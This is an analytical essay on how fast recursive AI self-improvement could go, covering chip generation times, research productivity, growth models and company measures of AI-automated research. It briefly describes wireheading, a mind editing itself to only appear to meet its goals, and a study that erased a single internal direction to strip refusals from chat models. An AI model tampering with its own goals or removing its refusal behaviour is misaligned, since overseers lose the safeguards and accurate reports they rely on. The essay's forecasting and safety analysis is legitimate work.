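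With a fixed generation time, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite too, however large the gains. The same is true whenever the generation time has a minimum. A singularity requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, and Ord proves that this happens under exactly two conditions:

- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total
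- the gains from the rounds add up to more than any finite number

If generation times keep halving, from 1 year to ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, they add up to two years. Times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly, so their total grows without limit. Ord calls the requirement that the total be finite the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose runner covers infinitely many stretches of a racecourse. The requirement on the gains is much easier to meet. Adding 1 each round is enough, and so is adding 1/n in round n.

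Ord illustrates the theorem with two extreme cases. In the first, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2ᴬ. This never produces a singularity, but if A starts at 1, it passes 10⁶⁰⁰ in just over two years. In the second, round n takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to A. This process takes about 100 years to reach a singularity, and after 20 years it has added only about 22 to A. Whether growth is singular is therefore a very poor guide to how abrupt a takeoff would be for people living through it.

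Ord thinks it is particularly likely that each round of improvement has a minimum length. If it does, and each round improves capability by a constant percentage, growth passes through four phases. At first, growth is exponential at the speed of human research. Then AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so the percentage growth rate climbs. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at machine speed. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

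The three-month minimum in the speed explosion produces the first three of these phases, with growth rising from about 1.4-fold to 16-fold a year. At 16-fold a year, computers would need about 17 years to gain twenty orders of magnitude, if heat didn't limit them first. The machine-speed phase could therefore be long, but Ord lists several ceilings well below the limits of physics, such as the best possible silicon chip, that could cut it short.

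The growth rate can rise even if the generation time isn't falling. If capability grows 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, each generation may be taking the same time but bringing a larger improvement. Ord suggests that AI companies should report their generation times, especially for training, because they can't be worked out from data on capability alone.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a related limit with a different model. He defines a reproduction number as the strength of the feedback from better AI to later research, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above 1, a small gain grows from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 it fades. In his basic model, more money or researchers speed up progress but don't change this number. When research is very fast, the length of the cycle becomes the limit,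 because a gain can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.5, a small gain can grow by at most about 22% a year if a cycle takes two years, or about fivefold a year if it takes three months.

Burtsev also shows that a group of organisations can have a self-amplifying loop when none of its members does. Suppose a chip designer and a chip manufacturer each have a reproduction number of 0.6 from their own improvements, and each gains a further 0.5 from the other company's improvements. Either company's gains would fade on their own, but the two together have a reproduction number of 1.1 if improvements pass between them without delay. The chip industry consists of specialised companies that depend on one another, so a loop like this could be missed by measuring any single company.

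### How long a round takes

The stages of AI and chip development have very different generation times. The table gives rough figures for current practice.

| Stage | Typical time | Consecutive rounds in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Redesigning an agent's scaffold | seconds or more | millions |
| Pretraining a large model | about three to six months | 20 to 40 |
| Making a batch of leading-edge chips | about three months or more | up to 40 |
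| Designing a leading chip | two to three years | 3 to 5 |
| Building a chip factory | two to four years | 2 to 5 |
| Developing a new way to print circuits | decades | fewer than one |

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and memory. An agent can rewrite its own scaffold very quickly, but Ord expects the gains to run out soon if the model itself doesn't change. Rounds of self-improvement that change more of the system, such as its chips, take longer. Extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the smallest features on today's best chips, took more than thirty years from the first experiments in the 1980s to mass production around 2019. TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024.

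Chip companies release new products more often than these times suggest because several design teams work at once, but this doesn't shorten the feedback loop. If a new chip helps engineers design better chips, those chips still have to go through design, manufacture and testing before they reach customers. A company can release a chip every year and still have a generation time of three years.

Digital minds would speed up the thinking and simulation behind a new chip much more than the making and testing of it. Suppose a chip generation takes 30 months, with 24 months of thinking and simulation and six months of making and testing the chips. Minds that work ten times as fast would cut the total to 8.4 months, and infinitely fast minds would cut it to six. If each generation doubles performance, performance could grow at most fourfold a year unless making and testing also became faster. This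 is Amdahl's law applied to an industry, with the physical work as the serial part.

The six months could shrink if better factories moved wafers through faster and better simulation replaced some tests. But each step in a factory deposits, etches or heats a material, and those processes take time no matter who designed them. A speed explosion that depended on such a factory would become exponential early, possibly after only two or three doublings.

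### Evidence from AI-aided chip design

AI already does some chip design. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) describes a system trained at Google to decide where the large blocks of a chip should go. The paper reports that the system took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human engineers, who could need months. Google used the method on its own AI chips.

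Other researchers have disputed the size of the advance. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) compared a version of the method with older automatic techniques and didn't find a consistent advantage. Google's researchers replied that the test had left out the system's training on earlier chips and used too little compute. Even if Google is right, layout is only one stage of a long project. If layout took three months of a 30-month project, doing it instantly would shorten the project by 10%.

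In 2025, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, an agent built on its Gemini models, had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming Google AI chip. It also sped up an important piece of Gemini's training software by 23%, which cut total training time by about 1%. The feedback loop therefore already exists, since an AI system improved both a future chip and the training of its successors. However, people chose the problems and checked the results, and the gains are far too small to change the generation time noticeably.

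### The research effort behind Moore's law

Each doubling has also become harder. Bloom et al. (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that sustaining Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They measured effort by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so their count of researchers also includes spending on equipment. Research productivity fell by about 7% a year.

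This rise in research effort weakens the case for a speed explosion less than it seems to. An 18-fold increase over about 43 years means that each two-year doubling needed roughly 14% more effort than the one before. If each doubling also makes digital researchers twice as fast, each generation takes 57% as long as the previous one, instead of 50%. If the first generation takes two years, the whole series takes 4.7 years instead of four.

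The delay is longer if better chips produce more researchers instead of faster ones. Suppose progress rises with the square root of the number of researchers, and we use the same history to estimate how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each round then takes about 76% as long as the last, and all the rounds together take a little over eight years. So the declining productivity that Bloom and colleagues found wouldn't by itself prevent an explosion.

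These calculations assume that research effort is the only input and that past trends continue. Transistor density now improves more slowly than it did for most of the period Bloom and colleagues studied, so each doubling may have become even harder. New factories cost tens of billions of dollars, and digital minds would still need that money however fast they think. The time and capital that manufacturing requires look like bigger obstacles than a shortage of ideas.

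### Better chips and more chips

Digital minds could increase their computing power by improving chips or by making more of them. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) treat chip technology and chip production as separate feedback loops, alongside a third in which AI improves its own software. They call an intelligence explosion "AI-technology" if software and chip technology drive it, and "full-stack" if chip production does too.

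Chip technology has the shorter generation time, since companies can often make a new design in existing factories. But a new design doesn't improve the chips already in use, so its effect depends on how quickly new chips replace or outnumber old ones. When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, 60% of all the computing power ever sold is less than a year old, so a better design soon makes up most of the stock. If sales were flat and the stock equalled six years of production, a design twice as good would take three years to supply half of all computing power.

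Expanding production requires factories, machines, power stations and raw materials, so AI has to be able to do or direct a lot of physical work. If robots and AI managers could use each factory's output to build another factory every three years, production would double in that time, growing about 26% a year. That is far slower than the current growth in AI computing power, which comes mainly from companies investing more and devoting a larger share of chipmaking to AI. Those sources of growth will run out, while factories could keep producing more factories for as long as there were materials and energy. Growth would accelerate if robots learned to build factories faster.

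Hutter similarly distinguishes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computers, from an outward one, in which computers of fixed efficiency take up more and more matter. He thinks the outward kind threatens people outside, who would have to compete with the expanding machines for resources. The inward kind might be merely interesting to them. That assumes the minds inside leave the outside world alone, which their speed doesn't guarantee.

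Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that all three loops together could increase effective compute by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. They expect the hardware loops to start more gradually than a software loop but think they could eventually become very fast. The hardware loops would also involve many more companies and countries, since no single company or country makes advanced chips from start to finish. A government that wanted to slow a hardware-driven takeoff could regulate factories, machine suppliers and power stations, and would have several years to see new ones being built.

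## How easily a digital mind can be improved

A change to a digital mind takes effect as soon as a computer loads the new version, whereas a better chip takes years to design, make and install. The hard part is finding a change that improves the mind. That difficulty depends on what Sotala called modifiability, which differs a great deal between uploads, minds that engineers design to be understood, and networks that learn from data.

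### Uploads

Anyone who can run an upload can copy it, alter the copy and test it without understanding how it thinks. Sotala credits this idea to Carl Shulman and imagines thousands or even millions of copies, each altered differently. Some alterations could mimic the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or genetic engineering. The experimenters would test each copy over a long period to catch slow damage, then delete the failures and start again from the best.

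Randomly altering copies of a mind and keeping the best one requires very little theory, but each extra copy adds less to the expected improvement. Suppose the alterations change ability by amounts that follow a bell curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1%. The best of a thousand copies will then be about 3.2% better than the original, and the best of a million about 4.9%, so a thousand times as much hardware makes the improvement only about one and a half times as large. Most random changes to a brain would probably do harm, so the real gains would probably be even smaller. Progress would come mainly from repeating the procedure, and each repetition takes at least as long as testing the copies.

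Some gains need no search. An operator could save an upload while it is rested and motivated, run it until it tires, and then replace it with the saved copy. The worker would always be fresh, but each replacement would erase whatever it had learned since the save.

Chalmers calls a method of creating minds "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent minds. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible, because beyond a certain point a more accurate emulation is just a more accurate copy of the same person. He expects emulations to help in other ways. They could run faster or in large groups, and experiments on them could teach researchers how brains work, which might lead to an extendible method.

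### Minds designed to be understood

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes that Yudkowsky used the term "seed AI" for a system designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. Such a system could look up how one of its parts works, see why that part is slow and write a better one.

A digital mind could also give itself new parts. Sotala describes Yudkowsky's idea of a "codic cortex", a sense for computer code. A human programmer has to work out that two differently written programs both calculate the Fibonacci numbers. A mind with a codic cortex would see this as effortlessly as we see that a blue object is blue under both yellow and red light. Sotala adds that improving a module that creates modules would have a disproportionate effect, since every later module would benefit.

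A mind that can edit its own motives can also damage them. In wireheading, a mind changes itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it isn't, and it may not want to undo the change afterwards. One safeguard is to require a formal proof that a change preserves the mind's goals. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber took this approach furthest in 2003 with the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody had implemented one when Chalmers discussed it, and he saw large practical obstacles.

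The main weakness of the idea of a designed mind is that nobody has built a generally capable one. The leading systems of 2026 all learned their abilities from data.

### Trained networks

A trained network's abilities are stored in its weights, which can number a trillion. Developers can change any of them, but they can't tell from the weights which changes would make the network more capable. The makers of an upload would have the same problem, but a network's developers also have the code, data and training procedure that produced the network. Chalmers expected machine learning to be extendible because researchers who had produced one AI could improve the learning algorithm and train the next one for longer.

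Engineers can change the recipe for training a model even though the trained model is hard to interpret, but testing the change is slow. An engineer can replace a module in an ordinary program in seconds, while testing a new recipe for a large model takes months of training, unless results from a small model reliably predict those of the large one.

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a network and lets developers make some changes on purpose. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues found where a language model stored certain facts and rewrote them one at a time, so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found that each of 13 open chat models had a single pattern of internal activity that largely controlled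 whether it refused harmful requests. Erasing the pattern stopped most refusals and had little effect on other abilities. The same year, Anthropic amplified a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge until its model described itself as the bridge.

These edits changed the factual claims in a model's output, the topics it covered, or the requests the model would carry out. They didn't improve the model's ability to reason or do research, which a takeoff would require. Finding where a network stores a fact is much easier than working out how to improve its reasoning.

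Sotala hoped that digital minds could pass skills to one another as self-contained modules. Trained networks can do this more roughly through distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output. In a newsletter post on software progress, Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. Distillation spreads abilities with little compute, but it doesn't by itself give the best model abilities that no model had before.

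### Whether intelligence follows from simple principles

All three kinds of mind would be easier to improve if general intelligence had a compact explanation. In *How Intelligible is Intelligence*, Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) define the intelligibility of intelligence as the extent to which efficient algorithms for it follow from simple general principles, as in physics, rather than combine many solutions to special cases. They argue that if intelligence is intelligible, one conceptual breakthrough could be enough for human-level AI, but that otherwise progress will depend on gradually adding hardware or accumulating special tricks. They suggest looking for evidence on this question in the evolution of animal intelligence and the track record of AI research.

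The distinction matters for takeoff speed because a new general principle could improve everything a mind does at once, while a special trick improves only one skill, so a mind made of ten thousand tricks might need a separate improvement for each.

Richard Loosemore's more fundamental doubt, as Sotala explains it, is that the parts of a mind may follow simple local rules and still produce global behaviour that nobody can derive from those rules. Designers then couldn't predict what a given change would do, even with a complete description of the mind. They would have to rely on trial and error, which is slower but doesn't rule out self-improvement.

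Deep learning partly supports both views. A few hundred lines of code are enough to train a small language model, and much the same design works for text, images and computer programs, which suggests that learning has fairly simple principles. But nobody can predict from the code what the trained network will be able to do, so researchers have to train it and test it. They have improved these systems enormously without understanding them in any detail, so progress doesn't require the kind of insight that Sotala's survey mostly discusses. It does require experiments, which use a lot of compute.

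### Whether better minds design better minds

Good's argument relies on the assumption that each machine can improve on itself by as much as it improved on its maker. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis. If it holds, a designer that becomes 10% more intelligent can create systems 10% more intelligent than those it could create before. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th successor is more than 100 times as intelligent as the original. But if the gains halve each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

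Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. He still finds an explosion plausible, because a 10% increase in the relevant abilities seems likely to lead to breakthroughs that increase them by more than another 10%. His example is the mathematician Alan Turing, whose design ability exceeded an average person's by a relatively small amount, but who designed a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important.

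Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that the Turing example is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Nobody denies that returns can be high for a while. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. The example is therefore better evidence about design ability than about intelligence.

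Chalmers has an answer to that last point, because his argument also works without any general notion of intelligence. It needs only an ability, such as programming, that helps a system create systems with more of the same ability. Other abilities would then grow to the extent that they correlate with programming, but the correlation may be weak. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman capacities in some areas with subhuman ones in others. If AI research needs both programming and good judgement about what to try, poor judgement will eventually hold back a system that improves only at programming.

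The thesis also depends on how we measure ability, as Chalmers concedes. If successive systems score 2, 4, 8 and 16 on some scale, each improves on the last by 100%. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the same systems score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the gains are 100%, 50% and 33%. Anyone who claims that returns are constant or diminishing therefore needs to specify the scale.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

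Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks how much a mind gains when it invests its own work in improving itself. He illustrates the question with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Such a reaction depends on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. It dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. The growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late, and without them k would have been below 1. If prompt neutrons, which arrive without this delay, had given the same k on their own, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The delay between generations of neutrons therefore mattered as much as the return, k, just as generation time does in Ord's models.

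Yudkowsky then sets out three positions on k for minds that improve themselves.

- **Below 1, a fizzle.** Many problems need exponentially more computing for each further step in performance, so w units of work might return only log w. An AI that invested a million units would get back about 14. Reinvesting those 14 would add almost nothing.
- **Slightly above 1, a gradual speed-up.** The world economy is full of intelligent people who reinvest what they gain, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. A single AI would contribute little beside billions of people.
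- **Well above 1, an explosion.** Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. This suggests that larger gains in intelligence don't require exponentially more effort.

Yudkowsky defends the idea of an intelligence explosion, arguing that the economy's steady growth is little evidence against it because humans have never been able to reinvest their gains in larger or faster brains, while an AI could. But his own evidence from human evolution is weak. He admits that his summary of it is "incredibly oversimplified", it compares lengths of time on a single path that happened to lead to us, and natural selection doesn't work as a researcher does. His more lasting contribution was to make the dispute quantitative, so that people who disagree about takeoff can each say what they think k is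 and what evidence would change their minds.

### Bostrom's ratio, worked through

Bostrom's formula for the rate of progress, optimization power divided by recalcitrance, makes it possible to calculate how much these assumptions matter. Let I be a system's intelligence, starting at 1. Suppose people keep supplying 1 unit of effort and the system adds I units, so that it does half the work at first. If R is the recalcitrance, then

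dI/dt = a(1 + I)/R

The constant a sets how fast I grows. The table uses a value at which people working alone would double I every 18 months in the falling-recalcitrance case. All three cases start at the same speed.

| Recalcitrance | Time to double | Time to grow tenfold | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as intelligence rises (R = 1/I) | 7.5 months | 15.5 months | just under 18 months |
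| Stays constant (R = 1) | 10.5 months | 3.7 years | 13 years |
| Rises with intelligence (R = I) | 15 months | 16 years | about 2,100 years |

Thorstad reports figures from Bostrom's book for three cases. If recalcitrance falls, intelligence becomes infinite at 18 months, and the equation is the same as Moravec's for humans and computers working together. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth settles into an exponential that doubles every 18 months. If it rises, growth becomes roughly linear. The time to the first doubling differs by only a factor of two across the three cases, so observers would learn little from early progress about which case they were in.

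Bostrom used Moore's law to argue that recalcitrance falls. If constant effort doubles a system's power every 18 months, each doubling delivers twice as much improvement as the last for the same effort, so recalcitrance halves each time. Thorstad objects that the effort wasn't constant, since Bloom and colleagues found that it had risen 18-fold. More hardware also doesn't bring a proportional gain in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would call today's computers 33 million times as intelligent as those of 1972.

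Both objections seem right, and they undermine the first row of the table as a default assumption, but they don't establish the last row either. In the equation, doubling a system's intelligence doubles the research effort it contributes, so the variable I has to stand for research ability. Moore's law is not direct evidence of how hard research ability is to improve.

### The case for diminishing returns

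The technologist Ramez Naam, quoted in Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI*, argued that making better minds probably gets disproportionately harder. Naam defines intelligence as the ability to do AI research and supposes that a mind of intelligence 1 can create one of intelligence 2. If the difficulty rises with the square of the intelligence, a mind of intelligence 4 is four times as hard to create as one of intelligence 2. Successive minds then reach about 2, 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7 and never pass 4. If the difficulty rises exponentially, as it does for exact solutions to many problems in chemistry and route planning, growth stops even sooner.

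Naam's ceiling comes from assuming that each mind designs its successor from scratch in a fixed time. As Gwern points out, a mind could begin by copying itself. If it had to do only the additional work, the same rule would give intelligences of 1, 2.2, 3.7, 5.4 and 7.1, and each later generation would add nearly 2. This removes the ceiling, but the growth is linear, so there is still no intelligence explosion.

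Gwern also doubts that we can learn much about minds from the mathematics of difficult problems. Proofs that a problem is intractable usually concern exact answers in the worst case. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, and the known exact methods can take exponentially longer as the number of cities grows. Yet researchers have solved a case with 85,900 cities exactly, and for 1.9 million cities they have found a route within 0.05% of the shortest possible. A mind that reaches diminishing returns can also use more hardware, which Naam rules out by fixing the budget.

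Small advantages can have large consequences. Gwern compares the chess program Komodo with Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Komodo's rating was 476 points higher, which gives it an expected score of 94% in a single game but a 99.8% chance of winning a match of five. Gwern also notes that a human brain has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat's. He doubts that each extra neuron added as much as the one before, but humans still came to dominate the planet. This is a good argument against the view that diminishing returns would make AI unimportant, but a weaker one against the view that they would slow takeoff, since the human brain took millions of years to evolve.

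Thorstad bases his case on research productivity instead of computational complexity. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s, though stricter safety rules probably explain some of that fall. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased agricultural research spending by more than 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad argues that this pattern comes from the problems, not the researchers, so replacing people with AI won't remove it. He adds that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, as in Amdahl's law.

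He also cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. In every case, exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. At least for the two games, this result again depends on how performance is measured. Their ratings are logarithmic, so each additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected wins per loss by ten, and a linear rise in rating means an exponential rise in the odds of winning.

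Thorstad challenged defenders of the singularity hypothesis to name a plausible measure of intelligence that had grown exponentially. METR's time horizon, published a year after his paper, is a candidate, since it doubled about every seven months for six years. But developers increased their compute exponentially over the same period, so the trend doesn't show that progress would be exponential if inputs stopped growing.

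Much of the remaining disagreement is about how large an explosion has to be. Thorstad argues against the hypothesis that growth will stay exponential or faster until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants that falling research productivity may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Gwern replies that growth doesn't have to continue indefinitely, because improvement that stops anywhere well above the human level would still be enormously important. Both can be right. If an AI became ten times as productive as the best human researchers within a year and then stalled, the hypothesis Thorstad attacks would be false, but people might still have too little time to respond.

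Progress can speed up even as research productivity falls, because the number of researchers can rise. This happens if each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one requires. The returns to software research measure how the capacity added compares with the capacity required.

### How fast AI software has been improving

The 43,000-fold gain on a production-planning problem that Sotala cites from a presidential report came from better algorithms over 15 years, or roughly a doubling every year. The same report gives a gain of about 30,000-fold in mixed integer programming, another kind of optimisation problem, between 1991 and 2008, or about 1.8-fold a year. Human mathematicians achieved both gains on well-defined problems that people had already studied for decades. Rapid improvement through software alone has therefore happened before, but it didn't set off an intelligence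 explosion in either case, because the improved algorithms couldn't do mathematical research.

Researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency in AI by how much less compute it takes each year to train a model to a given level. An Epoch AI post collects the estimates. Ho and colleagues (2024) and Whitfill and colleagues both estimate that the compute needed falls about 3-fold a year. Ho and colleagues (2025) get 6-fold with their main method and 20-fold with another, and Scher (2025) finds a median of 16-fold. The uncertainty within each study is larger than the differences between them. For example, the 95% interval around the 2024 estimate runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The best guess in the post, which includes later stages of training, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

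The estimates vary widely partly because companies rarely publish how much compute they used. Some methods compare models that reached similar scores at different dates, which can give absurd results when the dates are close together. GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4 with roughly a fifth of the compute and came out a month later. At that rate, the gain over a year would be 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold. Other methods fit an equation to many models at once, so their results depend on the equation's assumptions. One common assumption is that all companies have equally good software at any given time. Whitfill has argued that this alone could make an estimate up to nine times too high. The studies also differ in how they measure ability and how much of post-training they capture, and developers may tune their models to the benchmarks.

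It is also unclear what the estimates measure. If training efficiency had improved 10-fold a year, it would have risen about a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although the two models have fairly similar designs. Epoch AI offers two explanations, better data and greater scale. Developers now filter their data heavily and generate much of it with other models, including by distillation. Using an older model's output makes a new model's training look efficient partly because the calculation leaves out the compute used to train the older model.

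*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared a modern Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with an older type called an LSTM, and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient. With thirty times as much compute, it was 26 times as efficient. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the gap exceeds 20,000-fold, and most of it comes from two changes, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. The extrapolation goes five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment, so the exact figure is unreliable.

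At the slope measured in the experiment, if training compute grows 5-fold a year, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows about 2-fold a year without any new ideas. Some apparent software progress may therefore come from old ideas that work better as hardware grows, and it would stall if hardware stopped growing. If so, AI training recipes are harder to improve than a gain of 10-fold a year suggests. Data may be different, because AI systems can produce and check training material themselves, and capabilities rose over the past year without much growth in training compute.

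### How much AI now improves AI

Anthropic regularly tests how much its models can speed up a piece of code that trains a language model. By the company's figures, its best model made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. That is rapid progress on the kind of work that recursive self-improvement requires, but the task is narrow. It has a clear score, and the speedup depends on how inefficient the code was to begin with. Code that a company already uses to train its largest models has much less room for improvement. AlphaEvolve's changes to Gemini's training software, for instance, cut total training time by only about 1%.

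Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, covers a much broader range of work. It estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This figure is also self-reported, and Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. The rise within six months is more striking than the level, because even if the index measured shares of working time and Claude did its 26% instantly, the remaining 74% would limit the overall speed-up to about 1.35-fold.

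In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. OpenAI based this judgement on its own measurements. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to step in.

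Independent evidence is scarcer and less favorable. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result. Two case studies are too few to establish a general rule, and companies have released stronger models since. Still, the test measured whether experts would accept the research, which the companies' figures largely leave out.

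Lambert expected this pattern. He accepts that AI systems already improve AI, but he calls the process "lossy" because friction uses up more and more of the gains. He expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight, mainly because the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at lowering a single error score, while the best human researchers make many ideas work together. He says more than 90% of the difficulty in the last stage of training is gaining the final 1% to 3% of performance without making the model worse elsewhere. He remembers similar excitement about automated machine learning between 2017 and 2022, but the technology never changed his job.

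Lambert also doubts that large numbers of agents will help much. Copies of similar models tend to propose similar ideas, and people have to supervise them. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but Lambert thinks few people could come up with 300 to 400 useful tasks a day. Companies would also still have to decide which projects get expensive compute, though he considers that a smaller problem.

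The argument about supervision is the most vulnerable of these, because it assumes that people will keep assigning the tasks. If Claude really leads a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, it already chooses some of them. The argument about narrowness has held up better. The largest measured gains are on tasks with a clear score, and in the one test where outside experts judged open-ended research, the agents completed the engineering but failed at the research. A stronger test would repeat Kirgis and colleagues' experiment with newer models and many more unpublished questions, using judges who don't know whether a person or an AI did the work.

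## Self-improvement when hardware stands still or grows slowly

If AI systems could do all AI research as well as people do, progress would speed up at first, because a developer could run far more AI researchers than it could hire human ones. Progress might then keep accelerating even without more hardware, which would be a software intelligence explosion, or it might slow down as ideas became harder to find. Economists study these two outcomes with a model of research that predates modern AI.

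### The standard growth model

The economist Charles Jones introduced the model in 1995. Applied to AI, its central equation is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the algorithmic efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ represents the duplication penalty. The exponent β represents how much harder ideas become to find, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

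growth rate of A = δ L^λ / A^β

If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, software that is four times as efficient improves at half the percentage rate.

While people do the research, the amount of research labour, L, depends on hiring. Software efficiency, A, grows at a constant rate only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β. So if labour grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of software efficiency settles at λ/β times that rate. The ratio λ/β is the returns to software research, or r. Each time cumulative research input doubles, software efficiency doubles r times.

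Once AI does the research, the amount of labour depends on the software itself. A developer with compute C can run a number of AI researchers proportional to C × A, because more efficient software needs less compute per researcher. Putting L = CA into the equation gives

growth rate of A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

With C constant, only A changes on the right-hand side. Doubling the research input produces r doublings of software efficiency, and each of those doubles the research input again. Growth therefore accelerates as the software improves if r is above 1, which happens when λ is larger than β, and slows down if r is below 1.

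The table shows the results for constant compute, with λ at 0.5 and a first doubling that takes three months.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.84 | 16 months | 18 months |
| 1.2 | 0.94 | 23 months | 3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.16 | 5.3 years | 29 years |

When r is 1.2, growth is formally explosive, but each doubling is only about 6% shorter than the last, and the thousandfold gain comes just six or seven months earlier than when r is 1. The equation gives infinite efficiency after four and a half years when r is 1.2 and after 19 months when r is 2. Efficiency becomes infinite only if improvements take effect instantly, so any minimum generation time prevents it.

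If hardware keeps growing, software doesn't fade even when r is below 1. Suppose compute grows at a steady rate g. The growth rate of A is constant when the boost from C^λ exactly offsets the drag from A^(λ−β), which means

λg = (β − λ) × growth rate of A

Solving for the growth rate and dividing top and bottom by β gives

growth rate of A = g × r/(1 − r)

With r at 0.7, software grows at 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 times the hardware rate. If hardware grew 1.5-fold a year, software efficiency would grow about 2.6-fold a year. With r at 0.9, the multiplier is 9, and the same hardware growth would support software growth of about 38-fold a year. An r slightly below 1 can therefore produce a very fast takeoff without a software intelligence explosion, provided hardware keeps growing. Software growth would take years to reach its final rate, though. With λ at 0.5 and the same hardware growth, closing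 60% of the remaining gap would take about five years once software growth is near that rate.

Some papers define r differently. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord uses it for 1 + λ − β, the exponent of A in the combined equation. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.25, r is 2 by the definition above and 1.25 by Ord's. Both definitions have a threshold of 1, so either can be used to tell whether growth accelerates, but their other values aren't comparable.

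Ord also points out that a model like this describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence, because better software only increases the number of researchers. He regards the model Forethought published as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that worked better.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Under the model, researchers can estimate r from history by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded from the empirical evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research.

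Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, are more cautious. They estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lay above the threshold of 1, but the ranges were wide and extended below it. They found an explosion hard to rule out, and they warned that their measures of research inputs and outputs were very imperfect.

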